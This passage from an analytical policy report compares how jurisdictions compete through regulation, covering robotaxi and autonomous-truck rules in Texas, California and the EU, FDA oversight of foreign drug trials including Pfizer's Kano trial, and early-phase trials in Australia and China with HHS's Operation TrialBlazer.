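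The count also omits systems that a human must supervise at all times, which helps explain Tesla's figures. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and only 562 since 2016 (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). It carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but human drivers operate those cars with help from its "Full Self-Driving" software, and California treats the business as a chauffeur service. As of February 2026, Tesla held only the permit for tests with a safety driver and had not applied for any other. Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles and won seven regulatory approvals between 2014 and 2023.

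Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025, and for almost a year nobody outside the company had an official count of its cars. The Texas authorization does not test vehicles, but when it took effect, companies had to list theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported 42 vehicles for Tesla and 577 for Waymo.

Tesla's list then grew quickly, reaching 1,507 vehicles in mid-November compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese news report *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (凤凰网, 2026). But a registered car may not be carrying riders. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat cars designed for driverless use, but riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

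Miles driven are a better measure. Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one week of October 2026, slightly more than Waymo's weekly average there of 406,000. Nationally, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, about a seventh of Waymo's average. This comparison still favors Tesla, because Lambert had to compare Tesla's latest week with Waymo's figures for the spring.

### Heavy trucks arrive in California

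Trucks provide the clearest evidence that rules can change where companies test. Until April 2026, California banned automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads, no matter how good a developer's safety evidence was. Carrier Atlas reports that because of the ban, many California-based companies had to test their largest trucks in states such as Texas, and that at least 26 other states had more permissive rules. Texas, Arizona and Michigan allowed freight runs without a safety driver, according to Trucking Dive.

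California lifted its ban on heavy autonomous trucks in the same April 2026 rules that tightened requirements for cars. Companies must log 500,000 test miles at each of two stages, a million in total, before their trucks can carry freight commercially without a driver. Covington notes that 200,000 of those miles must be in California, which implies that companies can drive the other 800,000 elsewhere. Early testing in Texas can therefore help a company qualify in California. Texas motorists then share the road with the trucks when the technology is least proven, while California officials see the results before deciding whether to allow the trucks.

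Aurora and Kodiak received the first two permits in August, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between destinations. Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its office in Mountain View. The Teamsters, a union representing truck drivers, had already asked a state court to repeal the rules. It argues that the DMV did not properly study the economic effects of driverless trucks or weigh the danger to other road users.

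### Do light rules attract the least prepared companies?

Tesla's choices suggest that state rules do influence where companies deploy. It had made no progress toward California's driverless permits, and it launched in Texas, which asked for no test results. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has advised California's DMV and who doubted in 2015 that new laws attracted testing, rejected the idea that Tesla was waiting for officials. He said that "regulators are ready, and they are not." Tesla's early service in Texas was limited. A year after the launch, Insurance Journal published *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

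Tesla may have had other reasons to start in Austin, since its large Texas factory builds the Cybercab. It also objects to California's approach in principle. In comments to the DMV, it questioned the need for minimum mileage and mandatory road tests and called the reporting requirements overly burdensome. The minimum mileage could hardly have been an obstacle by October 2026, because Tesla's Austin fleet was covering more than 50,000 miles a day. If Tesla still prefers to stay out of California's permit system, it is more likely avoiding the review of its safety case or the disclosure of its failures. It does not avoid every regulator, and in August the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved its application to run up to 5,000 driverless vehicles in the county that includes Las Vegas.

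Waymo's presence in Texas is harder to reconcile with the idea that light rules attract weak companies. Waymo had passed California's reviews, and in May 2026 it had nearly 14 times as many vehicles in Texas as Tesla, which had not proved itself elsewhere. Texas officials could not distinguish between the two kinds of company from the state's application form.

A second explanation is that companies go where they find customers, engineers and good weather. Waymo's services in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix each drive more miles than Tesla's whole network. In August 2026 the utilities commission let Waymo expand in both California regions and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Uber, which now works with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro, also chose the Bay Area for its first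 robotaxi launch and Houston for its second (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). Kodiak could have stayed in Texas, but it began testing near its office within four months of the end of the truck ban.

Both states have large cities with little snow, so weather explains less about the choice between them. Market size also matters only if a company can enter the market. Waymo opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio in February 2026, soon after a setback in New York, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026).

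The market therefore seems to matter more than the rules to a company that is able and willing to pass California's review, while other companies start where the rules allow. This is less alarming than a general move to lax states, but it means the host with the lightest rules is likely to receive the companies regulators know least about.

### Why Texas tightened and California opened

Competition with California does not appear to have prompted the Texas law. The rules began in a separate bill, S.B. 2425. Its sponsor told a House committee that the 2017 law had left problems in how the state governed automated vehicles, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The sponsor wanted the DMV to be able to suspend operators. House members then added the rules to S.B. 2807 through a floor amendment. That bill was originally about whether trucking companies could require safety equipment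 without turning independent contractors into employees, and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) still gives this as its purpose.

A more likely cause is that robotaxis had become common on Texas streets. The people they inconvenienced or endangered were Texas voters, and the state had taken away their cities' power to respond. Revesz's theory predicts that a host will become more careful in these conditions, and Texas did, to a degree. The law also favored companies, since officials must approve a complete application, cities still cannot regulate automated vehicles, and no state agency may treat them worse than other vehicles.

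Competition probably had more influence on California's truck rules. California companies had been testing in Texas for years, and the DMV promoted the change as "opening the California market" to driverless freight. But California also demanded more of robotaxi companies on the same day, which it would have had little reason to do if it were simply giving way to its rivals. For trucks, it replaced a ban on every heavy autonomous truck, regardless of safety, with a demanding review.

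The Texas and California systems have become more similar in form. Both states now require approval before a commercial driverless service can start, require a plan for emergency crews, and can suspend an operator. They still differ on who checks that a vehicle is safe, and that difference may have grown, because California began requiring a safety case a month before Texas began enforcing its requirement for a signed statement.

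### States that stay out, and a federal government that may step in

Many states have not joined the contest. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reported in July 2026 that bills on autonomous vehicles had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois. Unions worried about drivers' jobs helped defeat legislation in many states. If this were a simple race to the bottom, these states would have hurried to match Texas. Their legislators evidently thought the threat to jobs, or the political risk, outweighed the benefits of hosting a robotaxi company.

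Existing law may allow robotaxis even where a bill to authorize them has failed. Companies were already testing robotaxis in Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans, and those cities were drafting local rules. Other governments were considering rules that would make their jurisdictions less attractive to companies. A proposal in Washington, D.C., would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile. One in New Jersey would require at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only cars.

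Congress could end much of this variety by pre-empting, or overriding, state and local rules, but by July 2026 it had not passed a law on autonomous vehicles. The Trump administration was rewriting safety standards that assume a car has a steering wheel and pedals. Until it finished, a manufacturer whose design did not meet the old standards needed an exemption from NHTSA, normally limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The administration also planned to set performance standards for automated driving in the longer term. NHTSA was pressing robotaxi companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews.

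Covington thinks federal law may already override some of California's design requirements, such as an indicator showing that the automated system is on. Federal design standards would end competition between states over how a vehicle is built. States could still compete over permits, test miles and suspensions unless Congress took those powers away too.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In the European Union, by contrast, a manufacturer needs type approval for new vehicle technology, which means a national authority must examine the vehicle or component before anyone may use it on the road. An approval under common EU rules is valid in every member country, so a manufacturer can choose which authority to ask. This could lead the authorities to compete by being lenient.

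Tesla sought approval from the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for a supervised version of Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system rather than a robotaxi. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. For functions that the EU's common rules did not yet cover, Tesla relied on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* describes as an exception for such technology. An approval under this exception is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries can then recognize it one at a time, as Electrek (2026) explained, or RDW can ask the European Commission to put EU-wide approval to a vote of the member states.

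RDW approved the system in April 2026, and there is little sign that it was lenient with Tesla. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometers of driving in Europe. RDW also required monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. By the time of that account, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with the system available, without what RDW considered a relevant incident. The account is RDW's defense of its own decision, and Tesla's commercial confidentiality limits what outsiders can check.

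Nearly a dozen countries have since followed the Dutch, and Italy is the most populous to begin a rollout, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval requires support from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population. Germany's transport minister has backed quick approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors might allow hands-off driving throughout the EU based on one country's decision.

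The need for votes gives other governments some influence over the product. In November, with EU approval still pending, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including lowering the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Tesla also renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). These changes look like concessions, but neither source establishes why Tesla made them.

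Tesla accepted a year and a half of outside testing in Europe for a system that it could self-certify and sell in the United States. Texas could open its robotaxi market to Tesla without an examination, but no EU country could do the same for the European market. The committee is due to meet on December 15, 2026, and may vote then.

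## Drug trials abroad and the regulator at the point of sale

Drug companies have worked for decades under an arrangement like the one Tesla accepted in Europe. They can test a new drug in any country that allows the trial, but they cannot sell it in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the results.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first file an investigational new drug application. The FDA then has 30 days to review the plan and can stop the trial. The application is required because federal law bans unapproved drugs from interstate commerce, and filing it exempts the company from that ban, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010). The ban does not cover trials held entirely abroad, so the application requirement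 is a place-of-activity rule. Some countries require less, including Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator.

The approval that the company needs before selling the drug, by contrast, is a market-access rule.

### How foreign results reach the American market

Since October 2008, FDA regulations have set two main conditions for foreign trials that companies ran without an American application. The trial must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials and keeping records, and the FDA must be able to validate the data through an on-site inspection if it considers one necessary. According to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), the first condition requires an independent ethics committee to approve the trial before it starts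 and keep reviewing it, and researchers to obtain and document each participant's freely given consent.

A company can win FDA approval for a drug using only foreign data. Under 21 C.F.R. § 314.106, the results must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the researchers must be of recognized competence. The FDA must also be satisfied that the data are valid, and it can require an inspection.

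These rules give the FDA influence over clinics where it has no legal authority. A trial may take years and mainly produces data. If the FDA rejects the data, the company loses much of what it paid for, along with its route into the American market. The company therefore has a reason to make a hospital in Lima or Warsaw keep proper records, even if no local official would ask to see them. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026), the agency can refuse data from a site that it could not inspect. If it later finds false data, it can discard them and withdraw an approval that the remaining evidence does not support.

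The company also has to prove its case. Unlike a Texas official who doubts a robotaxi, an FDA reviewer who doubts a drug can withhold approval until the company provides better evidence.

### What inspectors saw in 2008

The threat of rejection works only if the FDA can find bad data. The Inspector General, who audits the FDA's parent department, tested this by examining every drug and biologic application the agency approved in fiscal year 2008. (Biologics are products made from living material, such as vaccines.) Of the 129 applications with trial data, 121 had enough information to show where the trials took place. Ninety-seven of these, or 80 percent, included foreign data, and ten contained only foreign data.

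The auditors could count both participants and sites for 193 trials. In those trials, 54 percent of the sites were foreign, and they enrolled 78 percent of the participants. FDA inspectors had visited 102 of the 5,459 American sites, or 1.9 percent, and 45 of the 6,485 foreign ones, or 0.7 percent. They had visited no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved. Peru was one of the 52, and it had 13,628 participants, the fourth most of any country.

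Officials blamed the gap on visas, translators and a schedule that usually allowed one week for a foreign inspection, including travel. Money does not explain it, because an inspection cost about $40,000 at home or abroad.

Western Europe accounted for 58 percent of foreign participants and 60 percent of foreign sites, which does not look like companies moving trials to countries with lax rules. The share of sites is better evidence than the share of participants, because a single Swedish trial enrolled almost 83,000 people at 14 sites. Without that trial, Western Europe's share of participants would fall to about 35 percent, behind Central and South America at about 40 percent, while its share of sites would barely change. Companies also had reasons to go abroad that had little to do with lax rules, such as lower costs, faster recruitment and the requirement in some countries for local trials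 before a drug can go on sale.

The study covered only one year, and the auditors did not verify the information the FDA gave them. The percentages also understate the agency's checks, because the FDA inspected at least some sites for almost all applications for new products and favored sites with many participants. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) found that reviewers now generally choose three to five investigators (the doctors who run a trial at each site) per application, using a tool that ranks them on 23 signs of risk.

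If inspectors visit four of a trial's 100 sites at random and one site has invented patients, they have a 4 percent chance of visiting it. If 20 sites have invented patients, the chance of visiting at least one is about 60 percent. Such a small sample is therefore much better at exposing widespread problems than a single bad clinic. The ranking tool should improve the odds when misconduct produces strange data, but it will help less when a clinic reports accurate results from patients who never properly consented.

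### Inspection coverage since then

The FDA keeps no complete list of trial sites, so a current equivalent of the 0.7 percent is hard to calculate. The available figures suggest that foreign sites are still much less likely to be inspected. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counted 2,836 routine inspections for drug applications from 2017 to 2023, of which 29 percent were abroad. Yet GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that about two-thirds of investigators in a subset of brand-name drug applications worked outside the United States. If both shares applied to the same trials, an American investigator would be roughly five times as likely to be inspected as a foreign one.

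FDA officials told GAO that this preference was partly scientific, because when an application includes trials from several countries, the American sites show how the drug performs alongside the other care American patients receive. They also said that domestic inspections were a more efficient use of limited staff.

Total inspections have partly recovered since the pandemic. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 completed inspections of investigators, compared with 437 in 2021 and 681 in 2023. These totals cover medical devices and other products as well as drugs, and do not separate foreign from domestic visits. European inspectors also covered few sites, visiting 357 of 70,291 between 1997 and 2011, about 0.5 percent, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials.

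McGuire and colleagues, who work at the FDA, report that 84.5 percent of FDA inspections at foreign trial sites required no action, compared with 79.8 percent at domestic ones. This is some evidence against the assumption that foreign trials are worse, but the FDA normally announces these visits in advance and does not choose sites at random. The study also leaves out sites that refused an inspection. *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) publicized a case in which inspectors could not get in.

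In the FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), agency leaders acknowledged that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without warning. They have promised more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, which test a drug's safety and dose in a small group of people.

More inspectors will not help if the FDA learns about a trial too late to protect its participants. If a company runs an early trial abroad without an American application, the FDA may not know that the trial exists unless the company later submits the results. Bollyky (2026) told Congress in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* that by then the participants have already received the drug and any harm to them is irreversible. If the drug fails and the company abandons it, the FDA may never see the results. Early trials often recruit healthy volunteers,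 who take the risk without any prospect of medical benefit.

### The trovafloxacin trial in Kano

In 1996 Nigeria suffered one of the worst meningitis epidemics on record, with more than 100,000 cases. The American drug company Pfizer was developing an antibiotic called trovafloxacin, or Trovan, and wanted to test it in children. Its doctors went to a hospital in the northern city of Kano, where the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was already treating patients, and enrolled 200 children. Half received trovafloxacin and half ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Five children given trovafloxacin and six given ceftriaxone died. Others survived with deafness, blindness, paralysis or brain damage.

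The trial became a scandal after the Washington Post investigated it in December 2000. Families alleged in court that Pfizer did not tell them that the drug was experimental or that the charity was offering a proven treatment for free in the same hospital. They also alleged that Pfizer gave the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would have made its own drug look better.

Pfizer denied wrongdoing. It said that parents had consented orally, that Nigerian officials had approved the trial, and that meningitis had killed and disabled the children. Meningitis does cause such injuries, and nearly equal numbers of children died in the two groups. But that comparison doesn't rule out harm from trovafloxacin if the other group received too low a dose, and it doesn't show whether the parents understood what they were agreeing to.

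Pfizer had a letter from the hospital's ethics committee approving the trial, but the Nigerian doctor who led the trial locally told the Post that his office had written the letter afterward and backdated it. A Nigerian government panel called the study "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug," but its report remained unpublished until the Post obtained a copy in 2006.

The FDA approved trovafloxacin for adults in December 1997 but never for children. In 1999, after reports of liver failure, it restricted the drug to patients with serious infections. These decisions limited who could take the drug in the United States, but they came too late to help anyone in the Kano trial.

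Compensation took much longer. An American court dismissed the families' lawsuit against Pfizer, but a federal appeals court revived it in January 2009, ruling that international law prohibits medical experiments on people without their consent. In July 2009 Pfizer settled with the state of Kano for $75 million without admitting liability. Up to $35 million was for participants and their families, and the rest was for health projects and legal costs. The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, 15 years after the trial. Pfizer settled the American lawsuits the same year on confidential terms.

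Nigeria also tightened its rules, partly because of the scandal. It set up a national research ethics committee, which issued a code for health research in 2007, and a 2014 law required researchers to obtain written consent. The FDA's 2008 rule also requires an ethics committee to approve a foreign trial before it begins. Inspectors can ask for proof of that approval, but as a backdated letter showed, it can be hard to establish years later what happened on a ward.

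There is little sign that Nigeria weakened its rules to attract Pfizer. The country already had little oversight, and the company went where it could find many children with meningitis. Revesz's argument that a host will protect its own residents assumes that the host's government can supervise the activity and answers to the people at risk, but Nigeria was under military rule in 1996.

Some of the harm spread beyond Nigeria. In 2003 Kano suspended polio vaccination for about a year after religious and political leaders claimed the vaccine was unsafe. The Pfizer trial was one reason many residents believed them. Polio from northern Nigeria then reached more than a dozen countries that had been free of it.

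### Treatments sold where patients receive them

Pfizer needed the FDA's approval to sell trovafloxacin in the United States. A company can avoid that requirement if its customers are willing to travel abroad. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has attracted companies that do this. A 2013 Honduran law let such zones write many of their own rules. In Próspera, a company in a regulated industry can choose the rules of one of several dozen countries or propose its own, as long as it carries insurance.

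Minicircle, a startup from Texas, used the zone to test a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. It then offered the treatment for about $25,000, mainly as a way to improve strength and slow aging. Minicircle did not need to show the FDA that the therapy worked, because it was not selling it in the United States.

A drugmaker that hopes for American approval has to pay for large trials before it earns anything from sales. A clinic in Próspera can charge its first customers, so it has less incentive to run a large trial, which could hurt its business by showing that the treatment does nothing. Customers can't easily judge whether the treatment works, since someone who feels stronger after an injection cannot tell whether the injection was the cause. They also fly home afterward, so doctors in another country are likely to deal with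 any delayed side effects, while the host keeps the fees.

The main threat to Próspera has come from Honduran politics rather than medical regulators. Congress repealed the law authorizing the zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera continued to operate, arguing that a treaty protected its investment, and sought about $10.7 billion from Honduras in international arbitration. Hondurans objected chiefly to the loss of national sovereignty and the possible loss of land. The safety of gene therapy played only a small part in the dispute.

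Montana has tried something similar inside the United States. Many states have "right to try" laws, which let dying patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved. In 2023, Montana extended this right to patients who are not terminally ill. In May 2025, it passed Senate Bill 535, which lets the state license clinics to sell experimental treatments. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial, and the patient must give informed consent. A clinic must also spend 2 percent of its annual net profits on helping Montana residents get treatment, so the state shares directly in the gains from hosting.

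Montana's law requires more evidence than Próspera does, but a Phase 1 trial mainly tests safety and dose. Researchers normally wait until Phase 2 to test whether a drug helps patients, then test it again in a larger group in Phase 3. Only about one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 wins American approval, so state law could allow a Montana clinic to sell many treatments that would later have failed.

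Montana has less freedom than Próspera because federal drug law still applies there. The federal right-to-try law of 2018 covers only patients with life-threatening conditions who have exhausted approved treatments. To supply anyone else, a company that ships an unapproved drug to a Montana clinic from another state still needs a federal exemption, which a state license does not provide. How much the clinics can sell depends largely on whether the FDA enforces the ban on these shipments.

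## First human drug trials in Australia and China, and the American response

The clinics in Próspera and Montana sell treatments that the FDA has not approved, but a company that takes an early drug trial to Australia usually still wants the FDA's approval. Because the agency accepts foreign data, the company can run the trial wherever it can start soonest and submit the results to the FDA. In June 2026 the US government began to change its own process because it believed it was losing too many trials this way.

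A Phase 1 trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. Researchers give a small group a low dose, watch for side effects, and measure how the drug behaves in the body. They then raise the dose in steps, traditionally after treating three patients at each level. They mainly want to learn whether the drug is safe enough for further tests, although a cancer trial may also give early signs that it works.

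Small biotechnology companies often have no revenue until they can show investors results from human trials. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants faster trials, reports in *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) that a typical company has about two years of cash and spends roughly $2 million a month. A company's valuation rises by an average of 87 percent when it moves from laboratory research to human trials. A country where human trials can start earlier therefore offers these companies something valuable.

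### From the laboratory to the first dose

The United States and Australia differ most in the manufacturing data they require. An American application must describe how the company makes the drug and tests its strength and purity. By law, every drug must also comply with good manufacturing practice, a set of standards for factories, staff and records. The FDA allows a lighter version for Phase 1, but its guidance is vague, and IFP found that companies often apply near-commercial standards out of caution. For a new biological drug, developing and validating a single potency test can take six months to a year. Companies also say FDA reviewers typically want several months of data on how well the drug keeps in storage.

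Australia exempts Phase 1 drugs from these manufacturing standards. It accepts storage data that cover only the dosing period, as long as the company keeps monitoring the drug during the trial. IFP estimates that the lighter manufacturing requirements save six to nine months.

The United States and Australia both expect safety data from animals. The FDA does not formally require experiments showing that the drug has a useful effect in animals, but many American companies treat them as compulsory. Australia asks only for data on safety and on where the drug travels in the body. The extra experiments are least informative for some gene and cell therapies, because animals may respond to these therapies quite differently from people.

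The company then files its plans. In the United States, this filing is called an investigational new drug application and runs from a few hundred to a few thousand pages. The FDA reviews it for 30 days and can stop the trial during that time by imposing a clinical hold.

Most companies running drug trials in Australia use the Clinical Trial Notification scheme. The company sends an ethics committee the trial plan and a brochure summarizing the evidence on the drug, and the committee reviews the science as well as the ethics. The company also notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which does not evaluate the plan before the trial starts. Under a separate approval scheme, the TGA itself examines the data before deciding whether the company may supply the drug. According to *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons,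 the TGA can inspect trial sites and demand information under either scheme.

American ethics committees, called institutional review boards, typically begin their reviews after the FDA finishes. Australian committees consider ethics and science together, and a company can meet with them as often as weekly. American hospitals also negotiate their own contracts over payment and liability, while Australia requires all sites to use a common agreement. IFP attributes about six months of American delay to ethics review and contracts. To change the trial plan later, a company must go back to the FDA and every hospital's committee in the United States, but normally to only one committee in Australia.

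IFP estimates that it takes about 26.5 months in the United States to go from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose. The FDA's formal review accounts for 30 days of that, or less than 4 percent. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), describes the 30-day period as comparable to those in China and Australia.

Even so, the review affects what companies do long before they file. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA put 125 of 1,410 first applications on hold, or 8.9 percent, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026). Given that risk of a long delay, a company with two years of cash has good reason to submit more data than the FDA needs.

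### What the timing figures measure

American officials and their supporters cite several figures to show that the United States is slow. The figures cover different parts of the process, and some are better supported than others. The last row comes from *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, an article by Mikhail, the head of the FDA's center for biologics.

| Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
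|---|---|---|
| 26.5 months in the US, 19 in Australia (IFP) | Choosing a drug candidate to first dose | Largely interviews with executives and investors, plus limited public data |
| 380 days on average in the US (HHS) | Requesting a pre-application meeting to filing | HHS cites no source |
| Up to 13 months in the US (HHS) | Added delay after filing, including ethics review and contracts | A journal article |
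| Fewer than 70 days in Australia (HHS) | Final trial plan to start of trial | A white paper by a company that runs trials for drugmakers |
| Up to two years in the US, nine months in China (Mikhail) | Completing a Phase 1 trial | Mikhail cites no source |

IFP's comparison is the most useful because it covers the whole path in both countries, but its figures are fairly uncertain. IFP calls the timelines representative and notes that they vary by type of drug. Elsewhere it puts the American process at 18 to 24 months, not the 26.5 months in its comparison. If the true figure were 18, the Australian advantage would disappear. The people IFP interviewed were well informed because they had experience of both systems, but many of them would also gain from lighter American requirements.

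The 380 days include laboratory and animal work, some of which a company would need in any country, so the figure does not measure time spent waiting for the FDA. The range is almost 700 days. HHS says companies may wait up to 60 days for the meeting, and it blames much of the remaining delay on companies misunderstanding what the FDA requires.

HHS reports regulatory approval in Australia in as little as 21 to 28 days, but this may be a best case. An older article, *The Regulatory Environment for Cell Therapies in Australia*, gives 8 to 12 weeks for ethics review and about 10 days for notifying the TGA.

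Australia is probably faster, since every source indicates that it is and companies pay to go there, but nobody has measured the gap precisely. A company may also only be postponing some of the work, because it will still have to file an American application if it wants to run its next trial in the United States. New drugs approved between 2010 and 2020 spent a median of about 8.3 years in clinical development, so saving 7.5 months before the first dose makes a modest difference to when patients can buy the drug. The saving matters much more to a company with two years of cash. On IFP's figures, a company that had that much when it chose its drug candidate would run out before its first American dose, but would have five months of cash left after its first Australian one.

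### A tax refund and a faster start

Australia also competes by offering companies without revenue a 43.5 percent tax offset on research spending, including the cost of Phase 1 trials. The offset is refundable, so the government pays it in cash to companies that owe no tax.

IFP estimates that Australian trials cost about 28 percent less before the refund. At that rate, a trial that costs $2 million in the United States would cost $1.44 million in Australia. If the full amount qualified for the refund, the company would get back about $626,000 and pay about $814,000. IFP more cautiously estimates the cost after the refund at roughly half the American cost.

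The refund makes it hard to tell how many trials Australia would attract through its rules alone. Companies told IFP that speed was a primary reason for going, and the figures support this. Seven and a half months of spending at $2 million a month comes to $15 million, far more than the refund on a trial of this size. But that total overstates the cost of delay, because some of the spending pays for useful work.

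The number of Phase 1 cancer trials in Australia rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022. North American companies sponsored 42 percent of the trials over that period, but Asian companies' share grew from 6 percent to 39 percent, so Australia's appeal is not limited to companies frustrated with the FDA. Australia ran 18.5 trials per million people in 2022, compared with 8.5 in the United States, but the United States still ran roughly six times as many trials because its population is about 13 times as large.

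### China's early trials

China worries American officials more than Australia does. HHS reports that China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. In 2024 China overtook the United States in total registered trials, with more than 7,100, or 39 percent of the world's trials. China's 2015 reforms cut approval backlogs, and it made further reforms in 2025. HHS now puts the time from early discovery to filing in China at 50 to 70 percent less than in the rest of the world. China also requires companies to commit to starting a trial within 12 weeks of applying.

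The American share of trials can fall while the number of American trials rises, so these shares do not show that trials left the United States. A Chinese company that tests its own drug in Shanghai, for example, raises China's share without moving a trial out of the United States. HHS's other evidence suggests that much of the growth comes from drugs that Chinese companies developed. HHS reports that global companies spent more than $137 billion on licensing drugs from China in 2025, and it cites a projection that Chinese companies' drugs will account for 35 percent of FDA approvals by 2040. Reducing American paperwork would do little to change how many drugs Chinese companies invent. Australia is better evidence that trials have moved, because so many of the sponsors there are American.

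For some of the newest treatments, including cell and gene therapies, China also allows investigator-initiated trials, which researchers start themselves instead of waiting for a company to take the drug through the usual application. HHS lists this practice among China's advantages, explaining that a drug can reach people if a researcher has the interest and the funding, while a comparable American trial might wait years. HHS also acknowledges "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control," without describing them. Its plan does not propose to copy the practice.

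### Operation TrialBlazer

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on June 22, 2026. The government openly said it was changing the FDA's process because it believed trials were leaving the country, whereas the influence of competition on California's truck rules was only a plausible guess. The plan's opening paragraph describes countries designing their rules "to lure early-stage clinical investment away from the U.S." Mikhail wrote that the president and the health secretary had directed the FDA to use every tool it had to reverse the trend. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) also attributes the response to competition from China, Australia and other countries.

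Many of the changes clarify what companies can leave out of their submissions. Some had been submitting more than six months of storage data, although under FDA guidance they need only enough to cover the trial. Others had described a full commercial manufacturing process for a drug they might soon abandon. The FDA has published clearer requirements and opened a telephone line for questions. It estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what Phase 1 requires.

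The FDA also wants fewer animal studies where it judges that they add little to safety, which in some cases means testing a drug in one species instead of two. It is considering a rule that would require a single ethics review for a trial at several hospitals.

The plan also covers the evidence a company needs to sell a drug. A revised draft guidance clarifies when one good trial, with confirmatory evidence, can be enough to show that a drug works. Easing this market-access standard would do little to bring trials back to the United States, because a company could meet it with foreign data too. Competition over where trials take place can evidently help advance changes that have little to do with location.

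The US government has also considered using access to the American market to bring trials back to the country. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) describes talks about charging higher fees for drug applications without American trial data. Some members of Congress want to bar the FDA from considering certain Chinese data when it decides whether a trial may begin. Either measure would make foreign testing less attractive without changing anything for volunteers in American trials.

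### Advisers paid by the applicant

The main part of the plan is a pilot program for first trials in people, which the FDA proposed in *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). A company would work with a Qualified Research Institution (QRI), such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials for drugmakers. The QRI would review the animal data, the manufacturing data and the trial plan, then give the company written recommendations that the FDA could also see.

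The company would then submit each part to the FDA as it was ready. FDA reviewers could point out problems early, and the 30-day clock would start only when the last part arrived. Meanwhile, the QRI would help start ethics review and hospital contracts. In Australia an ethics committee's judgment can be enough for a trial to start, but a QRI would only advise. The FDA would keep its power to stop a trial, inspect sites and disqualify researchers.

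The proposal drew more than 200 comments, and critics objected to it for opposing reasons. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed it as drafted, arguing that the FDA had not shown the 30-day review to be a major barrier. This objection is correct about the 30 days, but the pilot also addresses the months before and after the review.

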